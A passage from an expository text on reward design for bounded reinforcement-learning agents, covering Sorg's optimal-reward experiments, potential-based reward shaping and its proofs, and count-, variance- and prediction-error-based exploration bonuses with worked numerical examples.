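The agent again planned without a depth limit, using a model it learned from experience. The model predicted the next location from only the current sensor reading and the action. Inside the dark room, the next location also depends on which of the two cells the agent is in. With the objective reward, the agent kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

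Sorg and colleagues added a model-error feature so that the reward could steer the agent away from places it predicts badly. The feature has to distinguish a wrong model from ordinary chance, because even a perfect model cannot predict a random slip. When the model gives an outcome probability p, they record an error of 1 − p if the outcome occurs and −p if it doesn't. If p is correct, the average error is

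p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0

For example, if the model correctly predicts that a slip happens one time in ten, its error is 0.9 when the slip happens and −0.1 when it doesn't. The feature keeps a running average of recent errors for each outcome, in which errors due to chance mostly cancel. It then squares each average and takes the mean over the parts of the model.

In the dark room, the model's errors need not cancel. Suppose the model gives a move up an even chance of leading out of the room. Apart from slips, the move always leads out from the upper cell and never from the lower one. If the agent visits the upper cell several times in a row, each move up gives an error of about 0.5, and the running average rises above zero.

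An agent that avoids whatever it predicts badly might never learn anything, because at first it predicts everything badly. The researchers therefore added a bonus for rarely tried actions, which fades with experience. The best reward gave weights of 0.267 to eating, −0.963 to model error and 0.047 to this bonus. With this reward, the agent took the longer route and ate about six times as often as before.

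The fourth experiment put the same agent in a different world, called Windy, where a fan in the bottom middle cell blows away from the worm. In that cell, 95 per cent of moves carry the agent in the wrong direction. The model assumed that the agent's next location was independent of the worm's location, so it predicted the fan's effect incorrectly. With the objective reward, the agent kept trying to move through the fan's cell, although going around it was quicker.

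| Average meals per step | Random movement | Objective reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the last two rows, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the dark room or the fan. This may understate the gap in the Dark Room, where an unbounded agent could remember how it had entered and would probably walk straight through. Sorg did not build such an agent. The best reward instead made the agent very good at taking the detour.

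The researchers also swapped the rewards between the two worlds. In Windy, the Dark Room reward scored 0.0782, close to the 0.0806 scored by Windy's own reward. In the Dark Room, the Windy reward scored 0.0896, no worse than the Dark Room's own reward. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave a single reward that worked about equally well in both worlds.

The reward worked in both worlds because the agent stayed the same and each world contained a place the agent could not predict and a better way round. In earlier results, by contrast, Booth and colleagues' rewards often failed with a different learner, and Metoyer's failed in a changed world. Here the reward fitted the agent's weakness, so it worked wherever that weakness caused the same kind of problem. If the only way to the food led through a place the agent predicted badly, the same reward could keep it from eating. Sorg calls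 the transfer result small and preliminary.

### A learner with a coarse picture of its task

The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem that the researchers had not designed. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the joint between the two parts. The agent has to swing the arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer's score is the number of steps the agent takes to do this 50 times, and lower is better.

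The arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so a Q-learner cannot keep a table entry for every state. The agent divided each angle and speed into k bins and estimated values from 48 overlapping divisions of this kind. With few bins it treats different situations alike, and with many it has to learn about similar situations separately. The best k is not obvious, so the researchers tried a range of values for k.

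The objective reward is −1 per step. The search could add a term for the tip's height h, which ranges from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best reward was about −0.1 + h at every resolution, and it reduced the number of steps at all of them except k = 2, which was too coarse for the learner to use the height.

This reward is positive on every step when the tip is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent did not discount, so a perfect maximiser that could hold the tip just below the line would never finish the task. The Q-learner did not do this, and the height term guided it long before it first crossed the line. Like the penalty for catching fish, the reward suits this learner but not an ideal agent.

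The height term also relies on knowledge of the task, whereas a designer can use recency and model error in any environment. The Acrobot result is therefore evidence that mitigation works outside specially built grids, but not that general-purpose features work there.

### Why not improve the agent instead?

A designer whose agent plans too few steps ahead could make it plan further instead of changing its reward. To test which helps more, the designer would compare an agent rewarded with the designer's objective to one given a different reward, each with the best settings the computer allows. Finding those settings is intractable, so Sorg and colleagues fixed the agent's settings at reasonable values and changed only the reward. This can show that a new reward helps a given agent, but not whether the designer should have kept that agent.

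Two of the experiments come closer to an answer because they varied the agent as well as the reward. In Acrobot, at many of the resolutions, switching to a better reward helped more than switching to a better resolution. In the first grid, the best reward sometimes helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

How much computation a reward saves by replacing two levels of planning depends on the environment. It saves little in the grid, which has so few states that a planner can store a value for each and add a level of depth with one more pass through the list. If the planner had to follow every branch separately, two more levels would take 25 times the work, because five actions are available at each step. In chess, where a typical position has about thirty legal moves, two more levels would take about 900 times the work, so the reward would save much more.

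Sorg considers a more radical version of the objection. If the agent can't maximise the objective anyway, the designer may not need an agent that maximises a reward at all. The designer could instead search directly among all the programs the machine can run, as Russell and Subramanian's definition allows.

He replies that the designer gives up nothing in principle, since a suitable reward can make a planner follow any policy, and that rewards are convenient to adjust. The designer can reward the agent only for reaching the goal and let it find the way itself, reward each correct action to dictate the way, or choose any point between these extremes. The designer can leave more to a more capable agent.

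Sorg also argues that rewards should carry over to new environments better than fixed rules of behaviour. A reward affects behaviour through the agent's model of its surroundings, so the same reward leads to different actions in different environments. His evidence comes from swapping rewards between two environments, Dark Room and Windy.

These results don't show that finding a good reward takes little computation. Sorg acknowledges that he counted neither the search for the reward nor the computation of it at every step. Leaving out the second could greatly understate the computation required, because a designer could in principle move all of an agent's computation into its reward function and then describe the agent itself as simple.

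### Weak and strong mitigation

In *Strong Mitigation* (2012), Bratman, Singh and colleagues made the comparison that Sorg had left open. They call mitigation weak if a better reward exists for the agent, meaning J(R*) > J(R_O), however hard that reward is to find. All five experiments above concern weak mitigation.

Strong mitigation counts the cost. Suppose the designer has a fixed budget τ, such as so many milliseconds of processor time per decision. The designer can spend all of it on an agent that pursues the objective reward, or use part of it to search for a better reward while the agent runs. Mitigation is strong at budget τ if

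max J(agent with reward search) > max J(agent with objective reward)

where each maximum covers every setting, such as planning depth, whose total cost is at most τ. An agent that searches for a reward therefore has to make do with shallower planning.

Bratman and colleagues built such agents from two nested programs. The outer program, the critic, selects a reward and evaluates it by the objective score. The inner program, the actor, plans with that reward and acts. The critic cannot evaluate a reward by the next score alone, because a reward takes time to affect behaviour and the agent begins using each one in whatever situation the last one left it. One version of the critic therefore keeps each reward for a while before comparing it with the others, and another adjusts the weights gradually.

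They first tested planners of depth 3 to 11 on a small grid with moving food, for 20,000 steps. When the budget was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the designer did better with a shallower planner that searched for its reward. Above that, using the whole budget for planning was better, and a planner of depth 11 acted optimally with the objective reward. So on this grid, the objection from the previous section holds only when computation is plentiful.

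The result also held in larger environments, but with different thresholds. The researchers switched to UCT, a planning method that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. For agents given a model from the start, searching for a reward helped below about 8 milliseconds per decision in a larger grid, and below about 2 milliseconds in one with dark rooms. When agents had to learn their model, searching for a reward helped at every time budget tested, partly because the rewards led them to explore, which improved the model.

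In a simulated taxi task, a critic that chose different rewards for different states, in effect setting subgoals, did better than plain planning at time limits below about 4 milliseconds. A critic that searched for a single reward for the whole task did poorly. When the taxi agent also had to learn its model, even the first critic did badly, perhaps because the agent it guided kept changing.

The largest test was the board game Othello, against a fixed opponent that also used UCT. Adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the deepest search. But the agent that adjusted its reward still played better with the same processor time, because it needed fewer and shallower samples to choose good moves.

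These comparisons count processor time but not the designer's work in choosing the features from which the critic built its rewards. On the small grid, one of these features was the distance to the food, which already helps guide a shallow planner. In Othello, the agents that adjusted their reward learned from 30,000 games in each trial, while the conventional agents spent the same time per move on search and learned nothing between games. A stronger baseline would have used those games to learn which positions are worth reaching.

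## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers who add rewards to guide an agent usually want it to learn the same behavior faster. Researchers call this practice reward shaping, after psychologists' method of training an animal on a series of progressively harder tasks. Since 1999, they have known a simple way to add reward without changing which policies are optimal, and many regard it as the safe way to shape rewards. The penalty for catching fish in Fish-or-Bait does not follow this method, and neither do several of the other rewards that helped bounded agents.

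### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it find the goal, they gave it a small extra reward for riding in the right direction. Sorg reports that when they did not also penalise riding in the wrong direction, the bicycle went round in circles and never reached the goal.

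For example, suppose the goal is fifty steps away and worth 1, each step towards it earns 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Riding straight to the goal earns a discounted total of about 4.6. A bicycle that circles forever heads towards the goal half the time and earns slightly more than 5. Circling is therefore the better policy under this reward, and a more capable learner would still choose it.

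A penalty of 0.1 for each step away from the goal would remove the net reward from riding in circles, because each full circle takes the bicycle away from the goal as much as towards it.

### The theorem and its proof

A change to a reward function is policy-invariant if the same policies are optimal before and after it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of an added reward with this property:

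F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and Φ is the potential, a function that assigns a number to each state. The designer can choose any potential. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes the optimal policies. They also proved that any added reward without this form makes a wrong policy optimal in at least one environment. A designer who knows nothing more about the environment can therefore safely add only rewards of this form.

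The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a path of three steps, the discounted total of the added reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, leaving only those of the last state and the first.

Suppose two routes lead from a start with potential 5 to a goal with potential 0, where the task ends. The upper route passes through states with potentials 6 and 8, and the lower route through states with potentials 2 and 1. The agent earns 10 at the goal on either route, plus 1 on the first step of the lower route. Let γ be 0.9.

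| | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward at each step | 0, 0, 10 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Discounted total | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Added reward at each step | 0.4, 1.2, −8 | −3.2, −1.1, −1 |
| Discounted total of added reward | −5 | −5 |
| Discounted total of both | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The designer chose these potentials badly, since they are higher on the worse route. But both routes lose exactly 5, the potential of the start, so the lower route still leads by 1. In a random environment, a policy can produce different paths, but each loses the same 5, so the policy's average return also falls by 5. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

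This works only if the leftover term for the last state is the same for every path. In a task that ends, the designer can ensure this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the term to zero.

In the bicycle example, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance to the goal. The added reward would then have the same total whether the agent circled forever or rode to the goal, but the agent would get the reward for reaching the goal only if it rode there.

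The bonus for capturing a queen in chess can take the same form. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is 0.1 whenever the opponent has no queen during the game and 0 otherwise. The program gains 0.1 when it captures the queen, but loses it again if the opponent promotes a pawn to a queen or when the game ends. A perfect maximiser would no longer give up any chance of winning to make the capture.

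Designers can also scale a reward, for instance by doubling it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising every transformation of a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

### A head start for a learner

For many learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two Q-learners. One receives the added reward F, while the other instead starts with every entry Q(s, a) in its table raised by Φ(s).

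On the first step of the upper route, with a learning rate of 0.1, the learner with shaping starts at zero, receives a shaping reward of 0.4, and raises its entry to 0.04. The learner without shaping starts with entries of 5 for every action in the start state and 6 for every action in the next state. It receives no reward, so its update is 0.1 × (0.9 × 6 − 5) = 0.04, and its entry rises to 5.04.

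If both learners have the same experiences, their entries for a state always differ by that state's potential. This gap is the same for every action in the state, so the same action has the highest entry in both tables. The two learners therefore behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between a state's entries, as nearly all rules in use do.

Adding a constant to every reward, which Singh and colleagues had to control for in Hungry-Thirsty, is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the same potential. If that potential is 5 and γ = 0.99, F is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 on every step.

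Wiewiora concludes that if a learner stores its values in a table, the designer should initialize the table with the potential instead of shaping the reward. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and the learner can represent values only coarsely, because the potential can be any function of the state.

The equivalence also explains why a poor potential can greatly slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora cites results showing that when an agent has to find a goal, the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions it hasn't tested.

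*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, on a 25-by-25 grid, that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial action values, even when the potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return that perfect play would earn from each state. With this potential, in an environment without randomness, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so a single step is enough to judge an action. If the action values start at zero, the best action's value stays at zero after the agent tries it, tied with every untried action, so the agent goes on to test those as well. If they start slightly below zero, the best action's value rises above the rest the first time the agent tries it.

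Theoretical results also show that how much experience shaping saves depends on the agent as well as on the reward, even when the optimal policy stays the same. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), Dann and colleagues found in 2022 that potential-based shaping has no direct effect on learning speed for agents that explore by occasionally acting at random. Their learning speed depends on how optimistic their starting values are compared with the potential. The same paper cites a 2022 proof by Gupta and colleagues that some forms of shaping make learning more efficient for agents that learn a model of their environment.

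### The score at the end of a plan

Chess programs have long dealt with limited look-ahead by scoring the last position in each line of play they examine, for instance by counting the pieces. Programmers call this score a leaf evaluation because the lines of play form a tree, with the last positions as its leaves. Sorg proved that using a leaf evaluation is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

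The proof uses the same cancellation. Suppose a planner looks H steps ahead from state s₀, and let L be the leaf evaluation. If the designer uses L as the potential, then

total with shaping = total of objective rewards + γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀)

The first two terms on the right are what the planner would compute with a leaf evaluation. All plans start from the current state, so the last term is the same for every plan and doesn't affect the planner's choice. In the queen example, the potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the score of every final position in which the opponent has no queen.

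Two plans can start and end in the same states and take the same number of steps, but pass through different states in between. Potential-based shaping and leaf evaluation each add the same amount to both plans, whereas a general reward can favour one of them. Sorg therefore describes general rewards as path-dependent. These include every potential-based reward, so a designer who searches over all general rewards does not also need to search for a leaf evaluation.

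The extra freedom doesn't always help. If a planner evaluates every possible future exactly up to a limited depth, the optimal value function is a perfect leaf evaluation because it accounts for everything beyond that depth, so no other reward can do better. But the designer would have to know that function, and could then pick the best action by looking only one step ahead.

### A policy the agent may never reach

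Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for every agent because it concerns only the optimal policy. Sorg considers this a weakness for bounded agents, since a guarantee about the optimal policy is of little use to an agent too limited to follow it.

In the table, a planner that looks one step ahead and maximises the objective reward takes the lower route, because the first step on that route earns 1. With the shaping reward added, the first step earns 0.4 on the upper route and −2.2 on the lower one, so the same planner switches to the upper route and does worse. The shaping satisfies the theorem, but the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to count the −8 that cancels the misleading reward.

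Requiring invariance also excludes some helpful rewards, such as the one that kept the agent out of the dark room and the one that ranked worms above fish, because neither preserves the designer's ranking of policies.

In the optimal reward problem, requiring rewards to leave the best policy unchanged restricts the search to potential-based rewards. The best reward in the unrestricted set is at least as good by definition. Sorg ran two sets of experiments to test whether it is strictly better, using planners limited by more than planning depth.

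### Marble Maze

Marble Maze is a five-by-five grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and eight pits in random places. The designer earns 1 point each time the agent reaches the goal. The agent returns to the start after reaching the goal or falling into a pit. One move in five fails and carries the agent sideways.

The agent estimated each action's value by sampling only two possible outcomes every time it considered that action while planning. Such estimates are noisy, and a planner that always picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic. These errors occur throughout the tree, and a leaf evaluation cannot correct them directly.

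Sorg compared general rewards, which had one number for each combination of state, action and next state, with potentials, which had one number per state. He adjusted both with a gradient method to improve the designer's score. He also tested the exact optimal value function and leaf evaluations learned with SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning that estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour.

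Agents using the general rewards did better than those using the learned leaf evaluations at every planning depth, and came close to optimal behaviour. An agent using the optimal value function as its leaf evaluation did better when it planned one step ahead than when it planned three. Since the evaluation was already exact, looking further ahead mainly added sampling errors.

In a second experiment, Sorg made every move succeed and gave the agent the sampling planner UCT. UCT samples an action more often if it has done well so far, but its averages still include the results of many bad moves from early samples. A good state can therefore look bad because some samples fell into a pit soon after reaching it. General rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth tested, from 1 to 15, while learned leaf evaluations helped less at depth 15 than at depth 5.

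At depth 5, the planner also did better with a leaf evaluation adjusted by the gradient method than with the optimal value function. The true value of each state was not the most useful leaf evaluation for a planner that makes mistakes on the way to the leaves.

The comparison somewhat favours the general rewards. They have a separate number for every move, so they can store the best route directly. They also depend only on the state and the action, so they do not vary with the outcomes the planner samples. Othello was a fairer test because Sorg could give both kinds of reward the same number of adjustable weights.

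### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and the one with more pieces at the end wins. Sorg gave each square a weight and scored a position by adding the weights of the squares held by black and subtracting the weights of those held by white.

The potential-based reward was the change in this score from one position to the next, so only the final position in a simulated sequence of moves affected the planner's choice. The general reward was the score itself, given after every move. A black piece in a valuable corner therefore counted again on each turn it stayed there.

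The program played black, planned with UCT using 100 sampled lines per move, and learned its weights over 50,000 games. Its opponent was a fixed UCT player that planned to the same depth and used the objective reward, which was 1 for a black win and 0.5 for a draw. Sorg compared the general reward with three leaf evaluations, obtained from the gradient method, from SARSA, and from a million games in which a simple learner played against itself.

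| Planning depth in moves | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The general reward did no better than the leaf evaluations |
| 16 | The general reward beat all the leaf evaluations |
| 32 | The best general reward and the best leaf evaluation did not differ significantly |

Sorg expected the result at depth 2, because short lines of play leave little room for errors. At depth 32, the general reward was ahead at the end of training, but only because the SARSA evaluation got worse after about 15,000 games. At its best, that evaluation was about as good as the general reward.

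His explanation is that 100 samples are too few for lines of 32 moves, which cover about half a game, so the estimates may be too poor for either method to correct. He expected the difference to return with more samples, but did not test this. The Othello results support the case for general rewards at one of three depths, against a particular opponent and with a simple way of scoring the board. This shows that the best potential-based reward can perform worse than the best reward, but the advantage depends on the planner's settings.

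Sorg thinks the SARSA evaluation's performance fell because SARSA is designed to estimate true values, without accounting for how the planner will use them. The gradient method instead adjusts the weights according to how well the whole program plays, and it improved steadily at all three depths, even when it was restricted to potential-based rewards.

### When the designer cannot test every outcome

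Sorg could ignore invariance in Othello because a program could play tens of thousands of games and count the wins. Designers who cannot test an agent so thoroughly have more reason to want invariance. A potential-based reward rules out the bicycle's failure in advance, in any environment, even if the designer chose the potential badly.

Metoyer's bonuses failed once the agent could collect them without doing anything useful. If they had come from a potential, an agent that returned to an earlier state would have lost whatever bonus it had gained since leaving, apart from the effect of discounting. Novelty bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so they don't fit this form directly unless the designer defines the potential over the agent's knowledge as well as its surroundings.

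Invariance protects the designer only against mistakes in the added reward. If the objective doesn't penalise a self-driving car for using the shoulder, the optimal policy may use the shoulder with or without shaping. And an agent that is far from optimal, like the planner that took the wrong route, can still behave badly for its whole lifetime.

A designer who can test the agent in its actual environment and score the results therefore has little reason to consider only potential-based rewards. The designer can include them in the search and keep one if it scores best. There is a stronger case for leaving the optimal policy unchanged when the agent will face untested situations, provided it is capable enough to come close to that policy in them.

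Some methods try to keep the guarantee while fitting the reward to the learner. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists three desirable properties of a reward: invariance, ease of interpretation, and informativeness, which means helping the agent learn quickly. In one of Devidze's methods, an expert who knows the optimal policy chooses rewards to suit the learner's current policy and revises them as the learner improves. This method suits a teacher who can already solve the task, whereas most designers train an agent because they can't solve the task themselves.

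### Potentials that change during learning

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, so it doesn't directly apply when the reward changes during training. The potentials can still cancel if the program computes each state's potential once, when the agent arrives, and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves. The total then depends only on the first state's potential at the beginning and the last state's potential at the end.

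This is harder to arrange in modern systems, many of which store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, in random order. If the potential has changed in the meantime, the reward stored for one step may use an old value for a state while the reward for the next step uses a new one, and the two no longer cancel. Rescaling rewards during training can cause the same problem.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that change the reward as the agent learns, including some that replace the reward instead of adding to it. The survey also examines when guarantees of optimality still hold under replay buffers and rescaling. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a reward can change before it makes the learner unstable.

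## Bonuses for exploration and curiosity

One common reason to change an agent's reward is to make the agent explore. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated return explores too little, because its estimates leave out the value of what it would learn by trying something else. An intrinsic bonus for trying uncertain actions can stand in for that value.

### Two slot machines

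Suppose an agent has ten rounds to play on two slot machines. Machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B pays either 1 every round or 0 every round, and the agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B pays 1. It therefore expects 0.4 a round from B, so it plays A ten times and collects 5.

The agent would do better to play B once to see what it pays. If B pays 1, the agent stays with it and collects 10. If B pays nothing, the agent returns to A for nine rounds and collects 4.5. The average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7.

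The agent misses this because it plans as if its beliefs will never change. On that assumption, playing B once and then A nine times is worth 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9, slightly less than the 5 from playing A ten times. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that many standard algorithms, including Q-learning, choose actions this way, even though they revise their estimates after every step.

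A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and plans over what it will know as well as where it will be. This is easy with two machines, but most environments have far too many possible states of knowledge to plan over. A bonus lets the agent explore while keeping its simpler way of planning. In this example, any bonus above 0.1 for playing B makes the agent try it. The bonus makes up for the agent's limited planning, so a Bayes-optimal agent would not need it.

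### A bonus that counts tries

In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (2009), Kolter and Ng proposed a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state and β is a weight.

Suppose β is 0.2 and the agent has played A so often that A's bonus is negligible. The agent then values B at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and tries it. If B gives no reward, its estimate drops to 0 and its bonus to 0.1, and the agent goes back to A. With β = 2.4, the bonus after one, two and three failures is 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The agent therefore plays B three more times and forgoes a total reward of 1.5, although the first play had already shown that A is better.

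Kolter and Ng proved that, with a suitable β, the agent very probably behaves almost as well as a Bayes-optimal agent on all but a limited number of steps, which grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. As Sorg explains, the proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and is unsure only about where its actions lead, so it doesn't cover the slot machines. It also assumes an independent Dirichlet prior, under which the agent starts as if it had already seen each outcome a certain number of times, and learns nothing from one action in one state about any other state-action pair. According to *Bayes-CPACE* (2018), the result also requires the environment to stay the same when a task restarts.

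### A bonus based on the agent's uncertainty

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, designed a bonus that works with any prior:

bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_P √( Σ_s′ σ²_P(s′ | s, a) )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation, under the agent's current beliefs, of the average reward for taking action a in state s. The second term measures the same kind of uncertainty about the probability of reaching each next state s′. For machine B, σ_R is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. A single play reveals what B pays, so σ_R falls to zero and the agent wastes no further plays, however large β_R is.

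The bonus measures the agent's ignorance and excludes the randomness of the world. Suppose an agent has no idea how biased a coin is. The standard deviation of its belief about the chance of heads starts at 0.29. If half the tosses come up heads, it falls to about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.016 after 1,000, although each toss is as unpredictable as ever.

Sorg and colleagues also proved a guarantee for their bonus. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity lies more than η from its mean is at most σ²/η². A large enough multiple of the standard deviation therefore makes the agent's estimates at least as high as the true values, with high probability. Such an agent will not overlook a good action. Either it does as well as it expected, or it gains experience that corrects its estimate. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, it acts within 4ε of the best policy on all but

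O( Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps, where C(s, a) is the number of tries needed before the bonus for that action becomes small. In an environment without randomness, one try is enough. The proof assumes that the prior is correct and that experience with one action never increases the number of tries another one needs.

This guarantee compares the agent with the best policy for its actual environment, whereas Kolter and Ng compare it with a Bayes-optimal agent. If the chance that B pays 1 were only 1 per cent, trying B would lower the average total from 5 to about 4.6, so a Bayes-optimal agent would never try B and never learn whether it was the better machine. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that such agents can ignore some actions. An agent that must match the best policy has to check those actions, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*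 (2016) rates the variance-based method as slower than Kolter and Ng's.

The guarantee also requires a very large weight on the bonus. The proof sets this weight, β_P, to γS/((1 − γ)√ρ), with ρ = δ/(2S²A²), for S states and A actions. With five states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, that is about 31,000, in a task where the reward per step is at most 1. Sorg and colleagues instead tuned the weight in their experiments, and the best value in one game was 0.24. The proof therefore explains why the bonus has this form, but it doesn't cover the agents they tested.

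### Tests of the count and variance bonuses

Sorg and colleagues compared the bonuses in two environments. The first is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward and gives a reward of 1 at the far end, while the other sends it back to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. The chosen action has the other action's effect one time in five.

The second is Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a four-by-four cave with hidden pits and a monster. The agent can smell the monster from a neighbouring cell and feel a breeze next to a pit. It has one arrow and gets a reward of 1 for killing the monster, with a small penalty for each step. Each game has a new cave, so the agent can't use an earlier death to locate the pits or the monster.

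| Bonus | Chain, total reward in 1,000 steps | Hunt the Wumpus, average reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| β/n | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| β/√n | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Variance-based | 3,465 | 0.508 |

All the agents had the same prior and planned in the same way, and each bonus had its best weight. In the chain, with an independent Dirichlet prior, the differences among the three bonuses are within the margin of error. The theory predicts this because under that prior the standard deviation falls at about the same rate as 1/√n. Earlier researchers had derived the β/√n bonus without a prior. Sorg concludes that this bonus can also be seen as compensating for an agent that ignores its future learning.

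In the cave, a single breeze changes the odds of a pit in several cells at once. The variance-based bonus reflects this, but the count-based bonus does not. When the count-based bonus had a large weight, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that taught it nothing, such as turning in circles. But the variance-based bonus rewards reducing uncertainty even when this doesn't help with the task, so the agent sometimes kept looking for pits after it had located the monster.

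Later work relaxed some of the limits. In *Prior-Free Exploration Bonus for and beyond Near Bayes-Optimal Behavior*, Kawaguchi and Sato proposed a bonus for any prior that is not badly wrong. In *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012) made the agent's beliefs optimistic instead of its reward and proved a tighter bound than Kolter and Ng's.

### Bonuses learned by neural networks

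An agent that sees the world through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly every count is zero. It also can't compute an exact standard deviation over all possible worlds. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is.

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for errors in its predictions. As Lidayan and colleagues describe the method, one network learns to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, which leads it to learn features that represent what the agent can influence. A second network predicts those features of the next observation. The bonus is the squared prediction error, so it should shrink as the agent gets to know a place.

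Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the current observation rather than predicting future ones. A network with fixed random weights turns the observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network does this well for observations like those it has trained on and poorly for new ones, so its error is a rough measure of how rarely the agent has seen similar observations.

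*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the work since then, describes bonuses based on disagreement between models and on the diversity of the agent's experience. More recent bonuses use language models, for instance to suggest goals that suit the agent's situation or to reward the agent by comparing descriptions of events.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

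The count-based bonus falls to 1 per cent of β after 99 tries, and the agent then follows the objective almost exactly. This design is right when the agent's only problem is inexperience, but some of an agent's limits may be ones that experience doesn't remove.

Suppose machine B gives no reward now but may start giving a reward of 1 at any time. An agent with β = 0.2 that has tried B once has a bonus of 0.1 for it. That bonus stays at 0.1 however long the agent stays away, so the agent never tries B again. A recency bonus, like the one that helped agents search for moving food, grows with the time since the last try. If the bonus is 0.54 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of rounds since the agent last played that machine, B's bonus exceeds 0.5 when c reaches 14, and the agent tries B again. If B never changes, these checks reduce the agent's average reward by about 0.036 a round for as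 long as it runs.

Sorg credits Sutton with using a persistent bonus of this kind in 1990, for an agent that assumed its changing world was fixed. An agent that forgets also needs a persistent bonus. The agent that could not see the worm or remember where it had already looked had to search again after every meal. A bonus that faded would have run out early in its 200,000 steps.

### The noisy television

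A prediction-error bonus fades only if the agent can learn to predict what it sees. If the environment contains a television that shows a random image whenever the agent presses a button, the prediction error stays high, and the agent can keep collecting the bonus by pressing the button without learning anything.

Lidayan and colleagues reproduced this in a row of eight states. The agent starts at one end, a reward of 1 lies at the other, and an episode lasts eight steps. Near the start, a "watch" action moves the agent at random between two neighbouring states, so even its best prediction is off by one state half the time. The bonus is η/2 times the size of the error, so watching earns an average of η/4 per step. When η was 4 or more, a Q-learner reliably learned to watch and collected almost none of the real reward.

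Random network distillation partly solves the problem. An agent soon becomes familiar with the images on a television with only a few channels, but a television with endless new images could still keep the agent watching. Rare events can also hold its attention. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) recall that Burda's team found its agents lingering beside deadly hazards, which earned a bonus because they were rare.

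A variance-based bonus avoids the fixation in principle, because the agent soon becomes certain that the images are random. A penalty for poor predictions, which helped in the Dark Room, can also fail. Lidayan and colleagues cite agents that stared at a blank wall because it was easy to predict. Whether an agent should seek or avoid surprises depends on what it can learn from them and how dangerous they are.

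### Shaping over what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues extend potential-based shaping to novelty bonuses by letting the potential φ depend on h, the full history of what the agent has experienced:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

The value of a situation can be divided into what it would be worth under the agent's initial beliefs and what the agent has gained from information since. With nine rounds left on the slot machines, an agent that has not tried B can expect 6.0, and one that has just tried it can expect 6.3 on average, so the information is worth 0.3. Watching a noisy television adds nothing to the value of the agent's information, so a bonus for watching it is misleading.

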